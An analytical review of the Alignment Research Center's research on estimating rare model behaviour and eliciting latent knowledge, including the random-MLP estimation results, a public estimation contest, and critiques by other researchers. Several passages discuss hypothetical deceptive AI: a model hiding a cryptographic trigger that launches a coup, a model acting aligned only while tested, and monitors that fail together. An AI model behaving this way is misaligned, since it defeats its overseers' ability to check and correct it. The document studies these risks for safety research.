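ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that have no learned structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

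For a single neuron, this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another. The variance of the sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the sum also has a standard normal distribution, and its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. Cumulant propagation deals with this by carrying forward a summary of the distribution at each layer. Cumulants are the statistics in the summary. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method works as follows:

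1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K.
2. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which are 1 for each variance and 0 for everything else.
3. At each set of weights, work out the cumulants of the weighted sums.
4. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well, and calculate the cumulants of the result.
5. At the end, read off the average output.

Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need special care because they are much larger than the rest. When Wu and colleagues removed the steps that handle them, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

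For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a fairly small target error. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions had an error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. These experiments compared the methods at equal amounts of arithmetic, not equal running time. Most of the current program's running time goes on minor operations that Wu and colleagues expect to be able to speed up.

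The result for rare events is closer to what ARC needs. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that a neuron returned 1 only if its input exceeded 3. Their algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including even one such event. The algorithm outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

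The algorithm reads the weights of one particular network, but the theorem bounds only its average error across networks with random weights, so it can still do badly on a few. Someone could design weights on which it fails, and training might produce such weights unintentionally. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one without running any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

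### From random weights to trained ones

According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to start with good estimates for random networks and then work out how to adapt them at each step of training. Winer describes one way of doing this as turning worst cases into average ones. Weights that would be very unusual under one distribution may be typical of another.

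A network's second layer might be an exact copy of its first. This would practically never happen if all the weights were drawn independently, so an estimator guaranteed to work on average over such networks could still fail on this one. But if the estimator is given advice that the second layer copies the first, it can treat the network as a typical member of a different family, in which the first layer is random and the second repeats it. An estimator that works on average for that family will probably work for this network. The advice also makes the network shorter to describe, and ARC suspects that useful advice generally works by compressing the network. ARC hopes that a method for average cases will already handle any network that can't be compressed into a form that is quick to unpack.

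Even the copied layer isn't easy. ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs because they use the same weights over and over. It has made more progress on a very wide network with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail there because training may make the high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC's alternative method takes tables of coefficients as advice. In 2025, ARC believed that an explaining algorithm could learn these tables during training, but it had only partly solved the problem of adding up their effects quickly.

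Winer writes that good toy examples of finding structure would be a huge win and that continued failure to produce them would be "a huge red flag". AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC published, offers obvious candidates. One has 432 parameters and identifies the second-largest of ten numbers about 95% of the time. In August 2026, in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone and that it could not yet do so. It doubted that anyone else's interpretability methods could either.

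A reader replied that their own tool had calculated this network's accuracy from its weights and traced its mistakes to inputs that were nearly tied in rank, but the code was private. ARC also wants a general procedure that finds such explanations automatically, using about as much compute as training. Even if the reader's calculation is right, working out 432 parameters by hand or with a purpose-built tool doesn't show that such a procedure exists.

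### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average value of each neuron in its last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use it.

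The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of the organisers' third-order cumulant method over plain sampling fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

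Wu and colleagues had partly expected this. They conjectured that the error of a method of order K is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n the width. For a third-order method, going from four layers to 32 at the same width multiplies this limit by 8³, or 512. The organisers chose wider, shallower networks for the second phase to make cumulant methods more competitive.

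| Network | L/n | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 256 | 1/64 | Error 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 layers, width 256 | 1/32 | Falls behind at fourth order |
| 32 layers, width 256 (Phase 1) | 1/8 | Barely ahead of plain sampling, and behind improved sampling |
| 16 layers, width 1,024 (Phase 2) | 1/64 | The organisers expected depth to remain a challenge |

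The census covers only participants who published their methods. The leaders did not publish theirs, and their errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published method's, so some of them may have found something new. But the organisers' remark about sampling covered the best-performing methods, including unpublished ones.

Some entrants combined the two approaches. One calculated the average values in a middle layer analytically, measured how far a random sample differed from them, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This cut the error by a factor of about 2.4, and a more accurate calculation would have allowed a larger correction. Such a hybrid would suit a developer who only wanted good estimates, but it serves ARC's purpose less well because the sampled part still assumes that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. For this reason, Alignment Research Center's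 *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover a separate prize for ideas, favour mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling.

Submissions for the second phase closed on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd planned to rank the final entries on networks that nobody had seen. The first phase bears on whether ARC's standard was too strict. Its networks were random, with no deception or learned structure, yet ARC's methods still could not clearly beat sampling at a depth of 32 layers. Dropping worst-case robustness would not have helped, because entrants only had to do well on average.

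### Inputs from the real world

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised mechanistic anomaly detection, was even more pessimistic about low probability estimation, though he wrote before most of this work existed. One of his objections concerns where a model's inputs come from. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. All three coincide in eight prompts out of a trillion if the properties are independent, but in two out of 10,000, or 25 million times as often, if they always occur together. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends on what people write, and even exhaustive study of the model's weights might not reveal it.

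ARC usually replied that its estimates only had to reflect the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi had tried hard to understand this reply while at ARC and still couldn't explain it. If it meant finding the probability a scheming model assigns to the signal it is waiting for, he saw no difference between that and finding any other belief the model hides, which is the original ELK problem.

Winer's overview gives a more definite answer, which is that learning about the inputs from samples should be safe as long as the analysis of the model remains mechanistic. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world's data in that way. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and the model misbehaves whenever an input exceeds 3. If the true average is 0, this happens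 0.135% of the time. A hundred samples would probably include no such case, but they would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1, which puts the estimated rate between about 0.10% and 0.19%.

This works because the inputs are assumed to be normally distributed. Prompts don't follow such a simple distribution, and two unkind prompts in 10,000 are very little evidence of how often unkindness and untruth occur together. A wrong assumption about that would bring back Matolcsi's factor of 25 million. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though it now sees the problem as a series of bounded technical questions.

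Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could estimate rare behaviour in a large language model, even when the inputs are simple. His example was to give ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and estimate the probability that it writes a text of at least 100 words ending in a death threat. A story can reach that ending in countless unlikely ways. If the model can search the internet while writing, the probability also depends on what it finds. By contrast, the rare event in ARC's successful experiment was a single number exceeding 3.

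### The trigger that no test contains

When Matolcsi wrote, the only method ARC had tested experimentally did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that draws risky inputs more often and gives each one less weight. For example, if a tester makes a risky kind of input 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure it causes counts a thousandth as much. The only other result was a theorem about a toy setting. The 2026 result on rare events is considerably better, but it too comes from random networks, so it doesn't resolve his doubt about trained ones.

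He saw more promise in using the estimates as a training signal. An attacker would search for input distributions where the estimated risk is high, and developers would train the model to lower it. The estimates could be useful without being accurate, but they would have to be reliable enough that training didn't just teach the model to produce low estimates.

The attacker's task may be impossible. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody can currently factor. When someone eventually factors it, the AI can check the answer by multiplying, and it then launches a coup. Any distribution of test inputs that people write beforehand gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. So even a perfect estimate of the risk would be practically zero, and training to reduce it would not change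 the AI's plan.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that this is a problem. It wants the scheme to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, so that developers could train the behaviour away without factoring the number. "The prime factors of RSA-2048" is such a distribution, since people can describe it exactly but can't produce an example. A mechanistic estimator doesn't need examples, so it could in principle estimate what the model does when the factors are correct. Matolcsi believed that nobody had proposed an actual solution.

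The worst-case requirement is decisive in this case, because it means ARC can't ignore an AI with a cryptographic trigger unless it has an argument that training could not plausibly produce one. A developer who cared only about what training usually produces could reasonably ignore such an AI.

### What success would bring

Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving all three of these goals: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing the same for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Allowing for smaller benefits as well, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

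Christiano thinks a failure could show within 6 to 12 months, because ARC is now pursuing something specific enough to be wrong. He is also ready to drop any method that scales worse than training, so competitiveness serves as a practical rule for when to stop. Time may be short in any case, since in Patel's November interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

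Successful estimation would not by itself solve ELK. In the vault, the detector C judges footage. A perfect estimator could calculate the chance that the footage will show an empty pedestal, but with the perfect photograph in front of the camera, that chance is almost zero. Like the human simulator, the estimator would describe how things look on camera, and the owners still wouldn't know whether the diamond was there. ARC recognises this and leaves the problem to mechanistic anomaly detection. Its sketch adds a second detector, A, which returns 1 when C sees no catastrophe for an unusual reason, and trains the model to lower the average of the higher of their two outputs. ARC can't yet say how A would work.

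Better estimates might still help with part of the problem by predicting the results of inspections that nobody carries out. Without sending a guard into the vault, the owners could ask how likely one would be to find the pedestal empty tonight. That would expose a thief who had taped a photograph over the camera lens. For a suspected takeover, Christiano imagines asking what people would discover if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what alignment needs, though he calls them "far from bulletproof". A theft would still go undetected if the thief left a fake good enough to satisfy any guard. Detecting it requires an estimate about the diamond itself rather than what an inspector would see, and ARC has put off working out how to make one.

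## Whether the standard was a productive choice

People often conflate three complaints about ARC's combined standard: that no method could meet it, that it was a poor guide to research, and that it was the wrong measure of safety. These are separate because researchers may learn which failures matter by pursuing a standard they can't meet, and even an achievable standard may be far stricter than a developer needs. Only a working method or a proof would settle whether ARC's standard can be met, and so far there is neither. There is more evidence about what researchers learned from pursuing it and about how strict a standard safety requires.

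### One bad scenario

An entrant in the 2022 ELK contest who later reviewed the problem found it strange that a single counterexample could rule out a proposal. It seemed more natural to the entrant to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of misalignment. The entrant also asked what ARC would do if powerful AI were two years away and the worst case was still unsolved.

ARC's test doesn't distinguish between a method that produces a human simulator in half of all runs and one that does so in one run out of a thousand. A developer who has to train a model this year would want to know how often each method fails, but the builder-breaker game doesn't measure that.

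In practice ARC still saw value in proposals that failed its standard. Christiano and colleagues thought that a "best guess" approach to ELK would use many of the ideas in their report, although every proposal in it had failed. The contest then rewarded proposals that ARC later defeated. ARC also ruled out training on easy questions in the first round of the game, but this method is close to the honesty training that Wang and colleagues later tried on real models. Their training roughly doubled the share of honest answers, so the method was useful despite failing ARC's test. Many answers were still dishonest, and nobody has shown how many of those came from the mechanism in ARC's counterexample.

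ARC's best reply is that nobody had the probabilities needed to rank methods, and that failure rates measured on today's models might not predict later ones well. If predictors' concepts become less like human ones as the predictors grow, a method that fails in one run out of a thousand now could fail in most runs a few years later. But this reply doesn't apply to failures that would stay rare at every scale, and ARC's rule rejects a method for those too.

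The researchers also argued that if a solution exists, an ambitious goal narrows the search, because it rules out most approaches quickly and the builder can concentrate on the rest. This doesn't help if there is no solution, and Christiano thought the two possibilities about equally likely.

### What theory could deliver without a solution

Christiano and colleagues expected the research to be useful even if they never found a worst-case solution. People who hope ELK will be easy in practice can use a clear account of where the best strategies break down to decide what to measure in experiments, and to find alternatives if existing methods start failing. People who hope that weaker AI systems will help align stronger ones can use knowledge of where ELK fails to judge how far to trust techniques such as debate, and when it is unsafe to train a system purely on the final results of a subtask.

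Work on ELK has helped with measurement. It led to the experiments with quirky models and to the warning that an activation oracle may answer from reconstructed text instead of the model's knowledge. Without the distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator, a high score on a lie-detection test would look more reassuring than it is. Researchers seem to have made less use of the alternative methods proposed for ELK. They have mostly tested probes, prompts and honesty training, and have much less often tested the penalties that came closest to working in theory.

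The contest entrant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly 500, had engaged with ELK. The entrant credited the builder-breaker format with teaching newcomers to look for flaws in a proposal, though having so many newcomers on one problem may have reduced the variety of ideas.

### Contact with real models

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that they distrusted theoretical work on alignment because it lacked good feedback and had only a tenuous connection to real risks. Christiano and colleagues shared much of this worry, and expected many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out subtly misposed. They replied that the game provides feedback, since either side can demand more precision and an idea that nobody can make precise counts as a failure. They compared its role to that of proof in mathematics or experiment in the sciences. They added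 that every counterexample to ELK traces back to a situation where a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity.

But the game tests only whether a story is coherent, not whether real models behave that way. ARC planned to run experiments only on a method that had first worked on paper, and none did.

Interpretability researchers have faced a similar choice. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now tests its work on "proxy tasks", which give empirical feedback on progress toward a larger goal. One such task is to find the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one. Nanda was disappointed with the attempts at complete reverse-engineering, including his own team's, and warned that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress.

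The team ran into this danger with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a better score meant. It learned far more when it tested whether classifiers built on these features performed better on unfamiliar data and found that they mostly didn't.

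Nanda is writing about interpretability, but the same risk applies to ARC's standard, because surviving one more counterexample can also look like progress when it isn't. He doesn't rule out work driven by curiosity, but he advises starting in a setting that is useful anyway, limiting the time spent exploring, and then checking the result on a proxy task.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal. It cites increasingly simple and faithful descriptions of the circuits inside networks, and argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. ELK's defenders could reply more specifically that a proxy task needs a known answer, such as the goal that the researchers planted, so it doesn't cover facts that no human can check. Existing experiments on honesty and lie detection have the same limitation.

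Another of ARC's reasons for doing theory rather than experiments has weakened. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues said that models were too weak to show some of the problems they cared about. By 2025 Nanda was citing more capable models as a reason to turn to experiments. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sees no conceptual gap between a model that tries to earn reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one that would try to take over the US government.

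His conclusion is the opposite of Nanda's. If researchers can already see roughly how existing methods will fail, they gain little by waiting for those methods to break before thinking about new ones. He and Nanda agree about how much models have changed, but disagree about whether the field needs data or ideas more.

Researchers can plan for the worst case and still run experiments. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the worst case as the target of "control", a line of research that assumes an AI is misaligned and actively trying to defeat its safeguards. Control researchers look for ways to get useful work out of such a system while preventing sabotage, and they can test these on existing models. ARC experimented less with real models because it asked for a method that works on every model training could plausibly produce, and no set of existing models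 can represent them all.

### Asking for more than safety needs

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues against "robust grading", a strategy in which developers capture what they want in a loss function so accurately that a clever AI can safely optimise it. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls this strategy "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". The strategy seems to him harder than solving alignment as a whole. His criticism is not limited to ELK, but the ELK report proposed using a solution in this way, to construct a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise.

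Turner argues that a loss function shapes what a model comes to care about and doesn't have to mirror what its developers want. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging that he works hard. The child who wants the good judgement has a reason to trick his mother, so her judgement has to hold up against every trick he can imagine. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for tricks. In the vault example, an AI that wanted the diamond to be safe wouldn't search for plans that fool the reporter, so a reporter with a few flaws might be good enough.

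An AI that cares about its evaluations and an AI that cares about the diamond can behave identically while people are able to check, just as the two reporters can, so it is hard for developers to know which one they have. Christiano wrote in 2026 that an AI which simply wanted developers to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every test. Turner may well be right that a reporter can be less accurate once an AI has decent values, but that doesn't give developers a way to confirm that the AI has them.

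ARC hopes for a method that works however far developers scale up their models. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* objects to a similar ideal. Its author had come to picture a solution as an AI to which people would happily hand almost unlimited power, and now considers this "the wrong standard to focus on". One of the essay's starting points is the more limited goal of avoiding a takeover by misaligned systems.

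Nanda would accept a much weaker standard. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Wiblin, the host, said in his introduction that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

How well they fill the gaps depends on whether the methods fail in the same cases. Three monitors that each miss 10% of sabotage attempts will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attempts. The anomaly detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same tasks. Christiano expects monitoring and control methods to fail together too, once people relying on untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, which is roughly where the ELK problem begins.

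### Relying on weaker systems

ARC's standard called for a single training procedure that would work for every benchmark, however large. One objection to this requirement is that weaker AI systems could help align stronger ones. Developers could use one procedure for the next generation of models, then have those models help find a procedure for the generation after.

In theory this relaxation matters, because several of the 2021 counterexamples need an enormous predictor. For instance, a penalty on computation time favours the direct translator until the predictor passes a certain size. Developers could rely on the penalty below that size if they could tell when they were approaching it, but nobody has measured it for a real model.

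Each handover also has to go well. If each independently has a 98% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is only 82%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 99%. The plan therefore needs a method that is very reliable at every step, though not one that works in the worst case, and this reliability has to be shown for research that people may struggle to check.

Christiano doubts that the helpers would arrive in time to make earlier human work unnecessary. If existing methods break down, he expects people to gain months or years to find another approach, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. He pictures a chaotic period when immediate threats take up most of people's attention. AI systems might still produce conceptual research that only looks good in the short term, and people might be unable to judge unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to trust them. The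 ELK report had already argued that if AI systems are going to search for better alignment methods, people should do more of that work beforehand so that they know what to delegate.

ARC's own researchers now use AI extensively, and in 2026 ARC was hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. This fits Christiano's argument, since he expects AI to be most useful on projects that people have already made systematic. It is also a partial concession to the critics, because ARC no longer plans to reach its goal through human theoretical work alone.

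### Critics who think the problem is harder

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised ELK in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He worried about a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He argued against an imaginary spokesman for ELK and warned that he might be misrepresenting the plan. As he understood it, developers would train a reporter alongside a growing AI, use it to detect deception when it first appeared, and let gradient descent remove it.

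Soares had two main objections. The first was that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology accumulated in culture and not in genes, so developers might have no easy way to train the bad behaviour out. The second was that the AI's concepts might suddenly become too advanced for the reporter to interpret. As an illustration, he imagined someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scanner decodes the visual cortex well and keeps up as far as the primates, but it fails once one species invents language and starts reasoning about topology.

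A reporter that kept up would have to understand an alien mind, so it would probably need to be very capable itself. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through the same transition. Soares concluded that the proposal was "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

If Soares is right, a weaker standard wouldn't have made ELK solvable, because he expects this failure by default, not just in rare cases. He also thought ARC's worst case was too mild in one respect, because it covered the models that training might produce, while he feared what a model might become by other means.

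Christiano replied by asking for a concrete example of a computation on which ARC's approach would fail. He had already considered several ways an AI might gain abilities outside gradient descent, such as searching internally for good strategies or designing new algorithms that bring their own alignment problems. He thought some of these were real difficulties but that none changed the basic task. An AI that was still aligned would want its own improvements to be aligned, and would work on the problem as people do. To deal with alien concepts, ARC hoped to update the reporter after every small step of training so that the model could never get far ahead of it.

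Another commenter objected that the hard part might be finding a faithful, concrete description of the problem, and that Christiano was assuming it wasn't. Christiano answered that a concrete description didn't have to be formal, and that it was enough to give examples of the difficulty and say which approaches each would defeat.

Soares loses under the rules of the builder-breaker game because he never describes a particular model in enough detail, but he may still be right about the world. Updating the reporter after each training step covers only what training adds, and it offers no obvious protection if a model learns a great deal while running. Christiano and colleagues had suspected that such models accounted for much of the difficulty beyond ontology mismatch.

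### A translation nobody has defined

The missing definition of knowledge is another reason to think a looser standard would not have been enough. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admitted they couldn't specify what a direct translator should compute, or even say why a correct translation should exist. Their intuition was that the predictor's model forecasts well because it corresponds in some way to reality, and that the human's model does too. A direct translation would then go from the predictor's terms to reality and from there to human terms. Nobody has defined either correspondence. If someone solved the plain cases in the report, the researchers planned to look for others in which it wasn't even clear what the reporter should do.

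Soares raised a related problem when discussing a different proposal, training AI systems to be truthful. Even a diamond, which is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, is a hard target to give an AI. Truthfulness is harder because someone has to decide which ways of putting an AI's alien concepts into human words count as manipulation, and what the AI may honestly leave out. He thought developers would face this problem again with an ELK reporter that kept pace with a rapidly improving AI.

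The 2021 proposals failed on plain questions, but even a builder who overcame every known counterexample couldn't be sure of having solved the problem without a definition of an honest answer. Relaxing the standard wouldn't change that. A developer who accepts dishonest answers 1% of the time must still recognise them to count them, and spending ten times as much on training wouldn't provide a criterion for doing so.

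### A plan for when other methods fail

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues called solving ELK in the worst case ARC's "plan A". In 2026 Christiano argued more narrowly that ARC's work is the most promising single backup if more conventional methods break down, meaning that developers can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He put the chance of this happening before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

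He divides most current alignment research into three kinds and gives a way for each to fail:

- Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise well. Very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details.
- Others try to prevent a misaligned AI from doing harm. Models may become able to take over in ways that people can't stop.
- A third group works on detecting misalignment. Developers may find it and have no good response.

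Much of the field works on the assumption that such failures won't happen. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs. It lists several assumptions behind this work, including that deception is hard for a model without practice and that models learn a "fundamentally humanish ontology". The second assumption is in effect that ontology mismatch won't occur. With so many people relying on it, the field loses little if a handful refuse to assume it, even if they are probably wrong.

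Christiano also now thinks that an essay he wrote in 2016 concentrated too much on developing new methods and underrated scientific understanding. He believes that building such understanding should be "the large majority" of alignment work, with a bit of effort left for the most promising new methods. He is criticizing the 2016 essay, not ELK, but his new view gives theory a smaller place than the ELK report did. That report called for many more alignment researchers to take up the builder-breaker game, including those who mainly ran experiments.

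He acknowledges one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, which is that in 70–80% of cases existing methods could work in principle but developers may apply them too carelessly. He puts the chance that the methods break down at 20–30%, and his overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is about the same. Suppose both figures are 25%, and that half of the cases in which the methods break down end in a takeover. Those cases account for 12.5 percentage points of the takeover risk. The other 12.5 points come from cases where the methods could have worked if developers had used them better.

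One commenter thought this far too generous to existing methods, arguing that most alignment work consists of adjusting the tasks developers train models on, and that no technique now in use has a real chance of scaling. Christiano agreed that current models are not aligned, but thought developers could push existing methods much harder than they have. If the commenter is right, a backup is more valuable than Christiano claims.

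The case for a backup supports only part of the 2021 standard. It supports requiring competitiveness, which is part of Christiano's definition of a breakdown, and requiring a method to work even if training reliably produced models that game their training. But Christiano estimates that a breakdown of existing methods is a substantial risk, whereas the 2021 rule let a breaker reject a proposal over any coherent scenario, however improbable. A method that handled the breakdown he fears but failed on one model in a thousand would be a very good backup, even though it would have lost the builder-breaker game.
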